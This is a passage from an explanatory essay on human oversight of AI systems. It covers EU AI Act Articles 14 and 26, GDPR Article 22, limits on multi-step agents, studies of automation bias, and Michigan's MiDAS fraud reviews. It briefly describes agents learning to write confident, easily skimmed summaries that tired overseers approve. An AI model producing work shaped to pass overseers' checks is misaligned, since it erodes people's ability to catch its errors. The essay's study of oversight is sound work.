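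For emergency braking, people can exercise control mainly in advance. Baum and Laux mention that a human could adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it reacts, perhaps within a range set by law. Engineers can also give supervisors more time, for example by making a car slow down as soon as its software cannot reliably identify what is around it. If neither measure is enough, it is misleading to count the driver as a safeguard and unfair to blame them for a crash no driver could have prevented.

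### Agents that take hundreds of steps

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out many actions to reach a goal, often using other software as tools. The bank might use one to handle complaints about wrongly charged fees. The agent would look up the account, read old emails, recalculate the interest, pay a refund and write to the customer.

If an AI agent takes 300 steps to handle a complaint and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take two and a half hours. The employee could perhaps have handled the complaint by hand in that time. And 30 seconds may not be enough to judge step 212, which could depend on something the agent found in step 40. Some problems only show up across several steps. Opening a customer's file and emailing a contractor are each harmless, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking the file.

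Simple supervision also has problems, because an agent can finish the job before anyone understands what it is doing. Baum and Laux expect that reacting to agents' actions may not be enough, given their speed, opacity and scale, but that people can still set limits in advance. Overseeing agents is therefore largely a design problem, because someone has to decide beforehand what an agent may do alone, what it may do under observation, and when it must stop and ask.

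One way to divide the steps is by risk. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) would let AI handle low-risk routine work alone, require supervision for moderate-risk tasks, and leave high-risk decisions to people. They apply this division to whole tasks, but it can also work for the steps within a task. The bank's agent could read files and draft letters freely. It could pay refunds of up to €50 while a supervisor watches and can cancel them, but would have to wait for approval before paying more or closing an account. If only three of the 300 steps need approval, an employee can spend five minutes on each and finish in 15 minutes.

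The limits have to apply to what the agent does as well as what it can read. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into access to data, the right to draw inferences, the right to use tools and the right to act. Traditional access control covers only access to data. An agent that may read an account does not need permission to move money out of it, and separate controls at the moment of action can block the transfer while still allowing the agent to read the account.

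Limits on single actions are still easy to get around, even by accident. An agent that may pay €50 without approval could pay €49 a hundred times, so the bank also needs a limit on the total. Approvals can also become outdated, as in the case of the scattered tanks. An employee might approve a plan to refund "all affected customers" believing there are 20. If the agent then finds 20,000, it should ask again. The American weapons directive has a useful rule for this. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end it or get further input from an operator.

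The bank must also decide who oversees its agents. Often only the employee who started an agent and approves its requests knows what it is doing. Baum and Laux warn that this employee is part of the process and may lack the distance to judge it. For example, an employee who approved a bad refund has a reason not to look for a pattern of bad refunds. Baum and Laux suggest having someone at another level of the organisation review the overall results.

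A human may have little left to decide even when their approval comes at the right point. Just Security reports that the company Scale AI envisages "agentic warfare", in which agents combine incoming information and propose courses of action to commanders. The Pentagon's categories classify weapons, not the software that plans their use, so it isn't clear where these agents fall. A commander who picks one of three proposed attacks is in the loop, since nothing happens without an order. But like the shopper, the commander can't see the options the software left out, which may include not attacking.

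## Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people. Neither article uses the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop", and readers disagree about which of the two the Act requires.

### What the provider must make possible

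Oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The duty covers risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as data quality and accuracy. A software company therefore can't sell a bank a carelessly trained loan model and rely on loan officers to catch its mistakes.

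The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could program the loan model to hold back any refusal with a low confidence score, and instruct the bank to give each officer no more than 40 files a day. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Recital 73, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises, adds that some systems should have built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

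Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An overseer at the bank must be able to:

1. understand what the model can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, such as a sudden rise in refusals from one town;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
3. interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 60 is a 60% chance of repayment or a place in a ranking;
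4. decide not to use the model in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
5. intervene in the model's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An officer who has a stop button but cannot tell when the model is failing will press it too late, if at all. The weakest item in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the one on automation bias, because it only requires awareness, and people can know about a bias and still have it. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, lists "forced error" among the awareness measures in its guide to the article. Judging by its name, this measure probably involves showing overseers deliberate mistakes to see whether they notice.

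### The people the deployer appoints

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions. The German technology association VDE lists further duties, including using input data that suit the system's purpose and suspending the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

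A deployer can easily grant authority on paper and take it away in practice. If a bank allows its officers to override the model but cuts their bonus each time they do, the officers have a strong reason not to. The Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so it sets no minimum number of overseers and no maximum caseload. A bank with one overseer for 10,000 decisions a day is not automatically in breach, because a regulator would have to show that one person cannot oversee the model effectively at that volume.

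Compliance with Article 14 may be hard to prove. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the article sets a standard for what people can do, whereas regulators mostly see procedure, such as evidence that the bank appointed and trained someone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist could ask whether the bank's officers had attended a course. An experiment could plant 50 wrong refusals among 1,000 files and count how many the officers correct. The experiment would reveal much more, but the regulator would still have to decide how many corrections are enough, and Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

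### Two people for each identification

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone.

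The reason, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The two people may belong to different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people check matches "separately". Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and the first reviewer wrongly confirms 20 of them. If the second reviewer independently makes the same mistake 20% of the time, four false matches get through. If the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict and goes along with it 80% of the time, 16 get through, which is not much better than having one reviewer. Hiding the first verdict helps, but a close lookalike may still fool both people.

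The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception removes the second check where people may need it most. The exception has to come from the law, so a police force that is short of staff can't waive the check by itself.

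### Does Article 14 require approval of each decision?

Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a human on the loop, who oversees the system but need not approve each decision. The wording largely supports this reading. The article requires people to oversee a system while it is in use and adjusts the oversight measures to the system's autonomy, which would make little sense if every output had to wait for approval. The stop button it mentions is also mainly useful for a system that would otherwise keep running.

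The two-person rule is even stronger evidence that Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. For one kind of system, the rule allows "no action or decision" until two people have confirmed the match, in addition to the general measures. If those measures already required a person to approve every output, the legislators would only have needed to add a second person.

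Baum and Laux observe, however, that legal writing on EU law often equates human oversight with human presence in the decision chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), for example, leaves the final hiring decision to human resources staff "to ensure accountability and regulatory compliance", because the Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk.

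The text also gives this reading some support. Overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and someone who sees only monthly totals cannot do that. The passage on automation bias also refers to systems that make recommendations for decisions by people. But an overseer can have the power to override any decision without having to approve each one.

Article 14 therefore seems to require at least effective supervision and to leave the choice of design open. But in some uses, only prior approval will be effective. If a system's mistakes do serious harm immediately and nothing is lost by waiting, a supervisor who can only correct them afterwards does little to "prevent or minimise" the risk. Bauer goes slightly too far in writing that Article 14 does not require a human to be present, only to be able to override, because an overseer who is never present can't monitor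 the system.

### How it fits with the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions made by a machine alone, still applies alongside the AI Act. Article 22 concerns how an organisation reached a particular decision, while Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concern supervision of the system as a whole, so a bank can comply with either set of rules and still break the other.

| How the bank decides on loans | Oversight under the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
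|---|---|---|
| A clerk signs every refusal without reading the file | Not effective | Automated decision, so the bank needs an exception |
| An officer decides each case on the whole file, but nobody monitors the model | Probably insufficient | Human decision |
| The model decides, and a trained supervisor monitors it and can reverse its decisions | Probably sufficient | Automated decision, so the bank needs an exception |
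| An officer decides each case, and a supervisor monitors the model | Sufficient | Human decision |

Baum and Laux argue that good supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to demand. They are right about the clerk, but regulators and courts applying Article 22 already examine whether the human review was more than a signature, as they did with Uber's reviewers. The two laws therefore differ less than their wording suggests. The careful officer in the second row falls short because nobody checks for patterns across files.

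### Why adding a person does not change the class

California's privacy regulations exempt software if a competent person reviews its output, but the AI Act has no such exemption. Under paragraph 70 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification of a stand-alone system depends only on whether its intended purpose is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. A loan model still assesses creditworthiness when an officer checks its scores, so human involvement "has no effect" on its classification.

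Human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The law requires high-risk systems to have oversight, and if oversight changed their classification, the duty would disappear as soon as the company fulfilled it.

Some systems on the list can still escape the class under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a completed human activity;
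- detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepares for an assessment.

Human involvement can help show that a system has one of these limited roles, but the provider can't get an exemption just by adding a person. Software that sorts visa documents into folders could qualify. If it also labelled documents as "useful" or "less useful", its task would involve a value judgement and would not be narrow and procedural. Software may count as preparatory if it gives an official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends a decision in the case.

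A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their reliability or performance at work. Most software that scores loan applicants or job candidates is therefore not exempt, even if a person always makes the final decision. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting such software into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess parts that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

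Under the draft, even a reviewer with full authority to overturn a loan score would not change the model's class. This is stricter than Bauer's description, in which the draft denies the exemption if the person in the process cannot overturn the output.

This is less harsh than it may seem on a bank whose officers decide for themselves, because the score can still influence them and the bank would normally need to train and support them anyway. The more serious weakness is that providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, although the Commission wants them to interpret the conditions narrowly.

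The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them and that even the final version will not be binding. Only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation.

### The missing standard and the later deadlines

Companies would find it easier to comply with Article 14 if a technical standard spelled out what the article requires. The law presumes that a system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then lists in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline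 of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, but it covers providers' quality management, not human oversight.

The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute DIN released its version for public comment in August 2026, and comments closed on 7 October. The contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggest that it also treats oversight mainly as supervision. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Only the part on remote biometric identification is clearly about approval. It includes a clause on technically preventing the system from releasing identifications that nobody has reviewed. Other clauses cover the independence of reviewers, tests for automation bias, and what to do if a human cannot intervene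 in real time.

These technical details will affect people's rights, but standards bodies write them, not legislators. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called for more openness in this work.

The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Under the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

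Existing systems are exempt from the oversight rules as long as their design stays the same. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A police force could therefore run an old face recognition system until then without meeting the rules.

Other rules apply in the meantime. The AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and most of its remaining rules since August 2026. A bank that refuses loans automatically must already comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. Bauer notes that these contain disclosure duties and presumptions that make it easier to prove that a defective product caused harm. They could help someone injured by faulty software, but not someone who was refused a loan.

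### Screening job applications

Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank, divide AI recruitment into five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into lists of numbers it can compare, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

Whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision one considers. If 1,000 people apply for a job and software shortlists 30, the recruiter decides who among the 30 gets it. The software rejects the other 970 without anyone's approval, and the recruiter may never have opened their CVs.

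A human in the loop is the better design for these rejections because a day's delay does no harm and the GDPR restricts leaving them to software alone. Reading all 1,000 CVs at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is a lot for one vacancy, but it means a person considers every applicant.

With 50,000 applications, the same work would take 2,500 hours. In their guidelines on Article 22, the EU data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software for the first selection. A human on the loop is then more realistic. The recruiter could read a random sample of the rejected CVs, compare rejection rates between groups of applicants, and stop the software if something looks wrong. Sampling does more to improve the system than to help individual applicants. If 2% of 49,000 rejections are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about ten of them,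 and about 970 others will never learn that they should have been on the shortlist.

Both designs require a recruiter who understands the scores. Older software that counts matching keywords is fairly easy to check, though it misses applicants who describe the same skill in different words. Newer systems may use a large language model from another company to rate each applicant. Punzi and colleagues warn that the provider of the recruitment software may not get enough technical information from the model's developer, which also makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. An employer in that position should at least test the software on applications its recruiters have already assessed.

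### Face recognition by the police

Suppose cameras at a railway station compare 100,000 people's faces with a police watch list in one day, and ten of those people are on the list. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, about 100 people. Only nine of the roughly 109 alerts are correct, even though the system is right about almost every face.

The appropriate design puts a human in the loop between the alert and the police action. The software can compare faces without human approval, since most comparisons lead to no further action. But stopping or detaining the wrong person can't be undone. By default, two people must therefore confirm each match before an officer acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, four innocent people are stopped for every 100 false matches, compared with 20 under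 a single check. The second check also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer recognises 90% of them, about seven of the nine correct matches remain after two checks, compared with eight after one.

The risk of delay is a poor reason to drop the second check for every search, especially when the police are comparing a photo from last week's burglary with a database and have plenty of time. A government may argue that a suspect could board a train while the police look for a second reviewer. That risk justifies having reviewers ready, and perhaps allowing an exception for an immediate threat to life.

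Even where national law removes the two-person rule, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. For live face recognition in public places, this rule is in Article 5 and already applies. For searches of recorded images, the equivalent rule is in Article 26 and will apply when the postponed high-risk rules do. Article 5 also generally bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or suspects in certain serious crimes. These exceptions normally require prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

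### Control of a power grid

Of the software that helps to run a power grid, Annex III treats only safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Recital 55 describes these as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the grid to function. Orrick explains that the 2026 amendment also excludes software used solely for purposes such as optimisation or efficiency, provided that its failure would not endanger health and safety. Software that detects a dangerous fault and disconnects the damaged line would therefore probably be high-risk, while software that forecasts demand to save money probably would not.

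For this second kind of software, the best design combines limits that people set in advance with a human on the loop. Grid equipment has to isolate a short circuit within a fraction of a second, before an operator could read the alarm, and waiting for approval could spread the damage. Engineers can decide beforehand which lines the software may disconnect, how much power it may cut at once, and which hospitals it must never leave without power.

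Slower problems allow more supervision. A somewhat overloaded power line may take several minutes to overheat, so the software can start to redirect the flow while an operator watches and can cancel the change. If the software recommends cutting power to a district tomorrow evening because of an expected shortage, an operator has time to approve or reject the plan. The draft standard's clauses on reaction time and on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible seem to reflect these differences in available time.

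The stop button also needs careful design. Switching off grid protection could leave the grid unprotected, whereas switching off a loan model only delays some loans. For the grid, halting "in a safe state" should mean handing control to conventional equipment, which operators need to practise using.

### Oversight duties in Vietnam and South Korea

Vietnam's AI law divides oversight duties between provider and deployer much as the EU's does. Both laws require them to make human intervention possible, but not to approve each decision. Vietnam's law applies to existing systems sooner. Banks there must make theirs comply by September 2027, whereas an EU bank may keep using an existing model indefinitely if it remains unchanged.

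South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses the term "high-impact" AI. The category includes systems in energy supply, hiring, loan screening and the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations, if they may significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. All three examples above could therefore be high-impact. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such AI, or products and services based on it, to provide for human management and supervision. They must also have a plan for managing risks and, as far as technically possible, for explaining results.

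The Korean duty is worded more broadly than Article 14 but is less detailed. The Korean Act does not list what overseers must be able to do, and it has no two-person rule for biometric identification. The duty may also not cover some organisations that the EU would call deployers. For example, an employer that buys recruitment software and uses it only for its own vacancies may count as a user under the Korean Act, in which case the duty would stay with the software supplier. The supplier can train the employer's recruiters but cannot give them authority over the employer's decisions.

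Korea's enforcement is also milder than the EU's. In Korea, a business that neglects supervision can first expect an order to correct the problem, then a fine of up to 30 million won (about €20,000) if it ignores the order. In the EU, a large company that breaches Article 14 or 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### An explanation but no right to refuse

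These oversight duties bind companies and authorities but give the people a system assesses few rights of their own. Article 86 of the AI Act does give them a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

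This right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it can help people whom Article 22 of the GDPR does not. A job applicant could use it to learn that the recruiter saw only a shortlist and that the software had left her off it. It does not cover critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power because of grid software can't rely on it. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

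The AI Act does not give people a general right to refuse AI. An applicant who doesn't want software to assess her CV can ask the employer for an explanation after a rejection, but the Act doesn't entitle her to have a recruiter read her CV instead.

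## Whether human overseers catch the machine's errors

A loan officer with training, time and full authority over a model may still miss most of its mistakes. Laws that require human decisions or human oversight assume that a person improves the result. In most experiments on this, software gives advice and a person makes the final choice. People usually do better with the software than without it, but often worse than the software alone.

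### Green's two claims

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green claims that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies requires, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable.

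Much of the evidence for the first claim concerns automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the overseer does nothing because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, the overseer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Darapaneni and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including a 1999 study by Skitka and others in which students carried out a simulated flight task. The students followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

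Human overseers can trust one system too much and another too little, because they struggle to tell which outputs are wrong. According to Green, police in London believed face recognition matches about three times as often as the matches were correct, while American judges often rejected software's advice to release defendants and jailed more people as a result.

The usual remedies work poorly, according to Green's review. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Telling officials to weigh all the evidence doesn't stop them from giving extra weight to whatever the software emphasises.

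Green illustrates the second claim with a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers investigated badly but places more of the responsibility on the people who chose the system. He argues that if an algorithm needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

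The first claim has exceptions. Green reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistaken risk scores their software gave them. His review covers only people who judge individual outputs, not managers who look for patterns across thousands of decisions. The second claim is harder to test. Green shows that officials defend their algorithms by pointing to human oversight, but he doesn't show that they would have given up the algorithms without it.

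### A biased adviser for recruiters and lenders

In a 2023 experiment, the European Commission's research centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first had 528 people act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models left both out.

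Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model did not remove bias based on nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

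Yet even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice. They lost most of the benefit of its predictions, and its bias still influenced them.

Adding numbers is a poor substitute for a real job. The professionals had only about €4 to €6 at stake and never learned whether their choices were good. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. A real loan officer would know more about each applicant but would also have to consider an employer's interests.

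*BiasLab* (2026) describes another hiring experiment in which people deferred much more. Participants advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose equally between groups. The tasks differed, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but they make it risky to assume that all overseers defer equally. A bank would have to measure deference among its own staff when they use its own model.

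### Better than a person, worse than the machine

The broadest earlier evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

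*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation.

The effect size *g* puts results on a common scale, whether an experiment measured accuracy, errors or quality. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23). In decision tasks, which are closest to what a loan officer does, the gap was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

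The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. One team of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Compared with the AI alone, human involvement added four errors per hundred in the hotel review task and removed seventeen per hundred in the bird task. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. This is awkward for the law, because organisations often buy software because it outperforms their staff.

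The experiments varied greatly, so their averages are a poor guide to any particular bank or hospital. The experiments also measured only how well people performed the task. A loan officer might make a model's decisions slightly less accurate and still make the process fairer or easier to challenge.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes today's language models. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

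The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments included a test of the AI alone. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. The models in published experiments are usually older than those on sale. Still, the problem persists with newer AI, and a stronger model puts the overseer in the less favourable position more often.

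Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. People also improved more when the AI explained its output, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that both findings are correlations. A bank could test dividing the task by letting the model estimate the risk of default while an officer separately checks whether the applicant's file is complete and correct.

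### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan provides a rare comparison, outside the laboratory, between cases a computer decided alone and cases it passed to an investigator. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

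| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts, including Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), instead give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, smaller review. According to the Associated Press (2017), the smaller review covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone.

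The gap of 41 percentage points suggests that the investigators helped, but it doesn't measure how much. The agency did not assign cases at random, so the investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence. But the review included only people who had received a penalty. It left out anyone an investigator had cleared at the start, so investigators may have prevented more errors than the table suggests.

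Even when an investigator was involved, almost half the fraud findings were reversed. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why, based on about half of these cases. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages for a whole quarter over every week in it. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $500 in each of the thirteen weeks, and so worked while claiming benefits.

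An investigator who accepted this method would have confirmed the computer's mistake even after reading the file carefully. Other reversals had simpler causes. In 15% of them, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which supports the view in the Uber case that reviewers should hear from the affected person.

Some people whose fraud findings were reversed still owed money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The distinction mattered because state law set penalties for fraud at 400%. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. Victims waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

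Michigan stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a later law required human verification. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past* (2026) reports that the state now uses AI to help process applications for food aid. Human verification of these applications would catch a misread payslip, but would be much less useful against a mistaken rule that staff also apply.

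### Watching an agent at work

AI agents make the overseer's job harder because they produce finished work, not just a score. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers recorded what the participants did and where they looked.

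Participants readily found the defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed the silent ones but remained highly confident. Some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, much as a loan officer might confirm that a form is complete without checking whether the income on it is plausible.

The experiment had 36 participants and used only programming tasks, so it cannot give a general rate of missed errors. But it casts doubt on using overseers' confidence, or the time they spend looking at the screen, as proof of good oversight. Research in real workplaces is still scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

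Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseers also get worse over time. They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents, arguing that besides losing practice, overseers lose track of what the agent is doing and tire of approving routine requests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and train the next version of the agent on those approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even less likely.

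This is a position paper, and some of its claims are better supported than others. It is well established that people struggle to stay alert during passive monitoring. The evidence that AI use weakens people's skills is newer, and some of it is indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Critics may say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way.

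### Who takes the blame

An overseer who misses an error is often the easiest person to blame. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the company and its technology.

Htin applies the idea to the law in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Social workers who use risk scores can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

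Htin wants courts to look at the organisations instead, using a formula for negligence named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that satisfies

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital could spend €40,000 a year on testing whether its doctors notice the software's mistakes, and this would lower the yearly chance of a €2 million injury by three percentage points. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of €60,000, so skipping it would be negligent.

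Under Htin's proposal, deployers would have a duty to design the overseer's work around what people can do, which includes training overseers for failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised standard. Both deployers and developers would have to monitor the system and report failures.

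When software finds tumours from patterns no doctor can see, a doctor can still check the result by ordering a biopsy, so Htin goes too far in calling the burden of checking such software practically infinite. The defence for developers also has a weakness, because a company can follow every step of a risk management standard and still sell a system whose errors nobody notices. A court should at least ask whether the company tested the system with real overseers.

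Companies can also use the overseer to reassure customers before anything goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, modelled on "greenwashing", for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system look good without saying what the human does. They suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have on decisions and what evidence shows it. A bank would fail this test if it answered only that an officer signs each refusal.

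Wilson and colleagues also reject the loop metaphor. In a robot, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back, so a person can be in a loop. A loan decision goes out to the applicant and does not return. That difference is real, but "in the loop" is still a useful label if a law defines it by whether the decision needs a person's approval. They also infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The analysis compared human-AI combinations with the AI alone, so a better model could leave the combination further behind the AI and still improve the final decisions.

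### What overseers need

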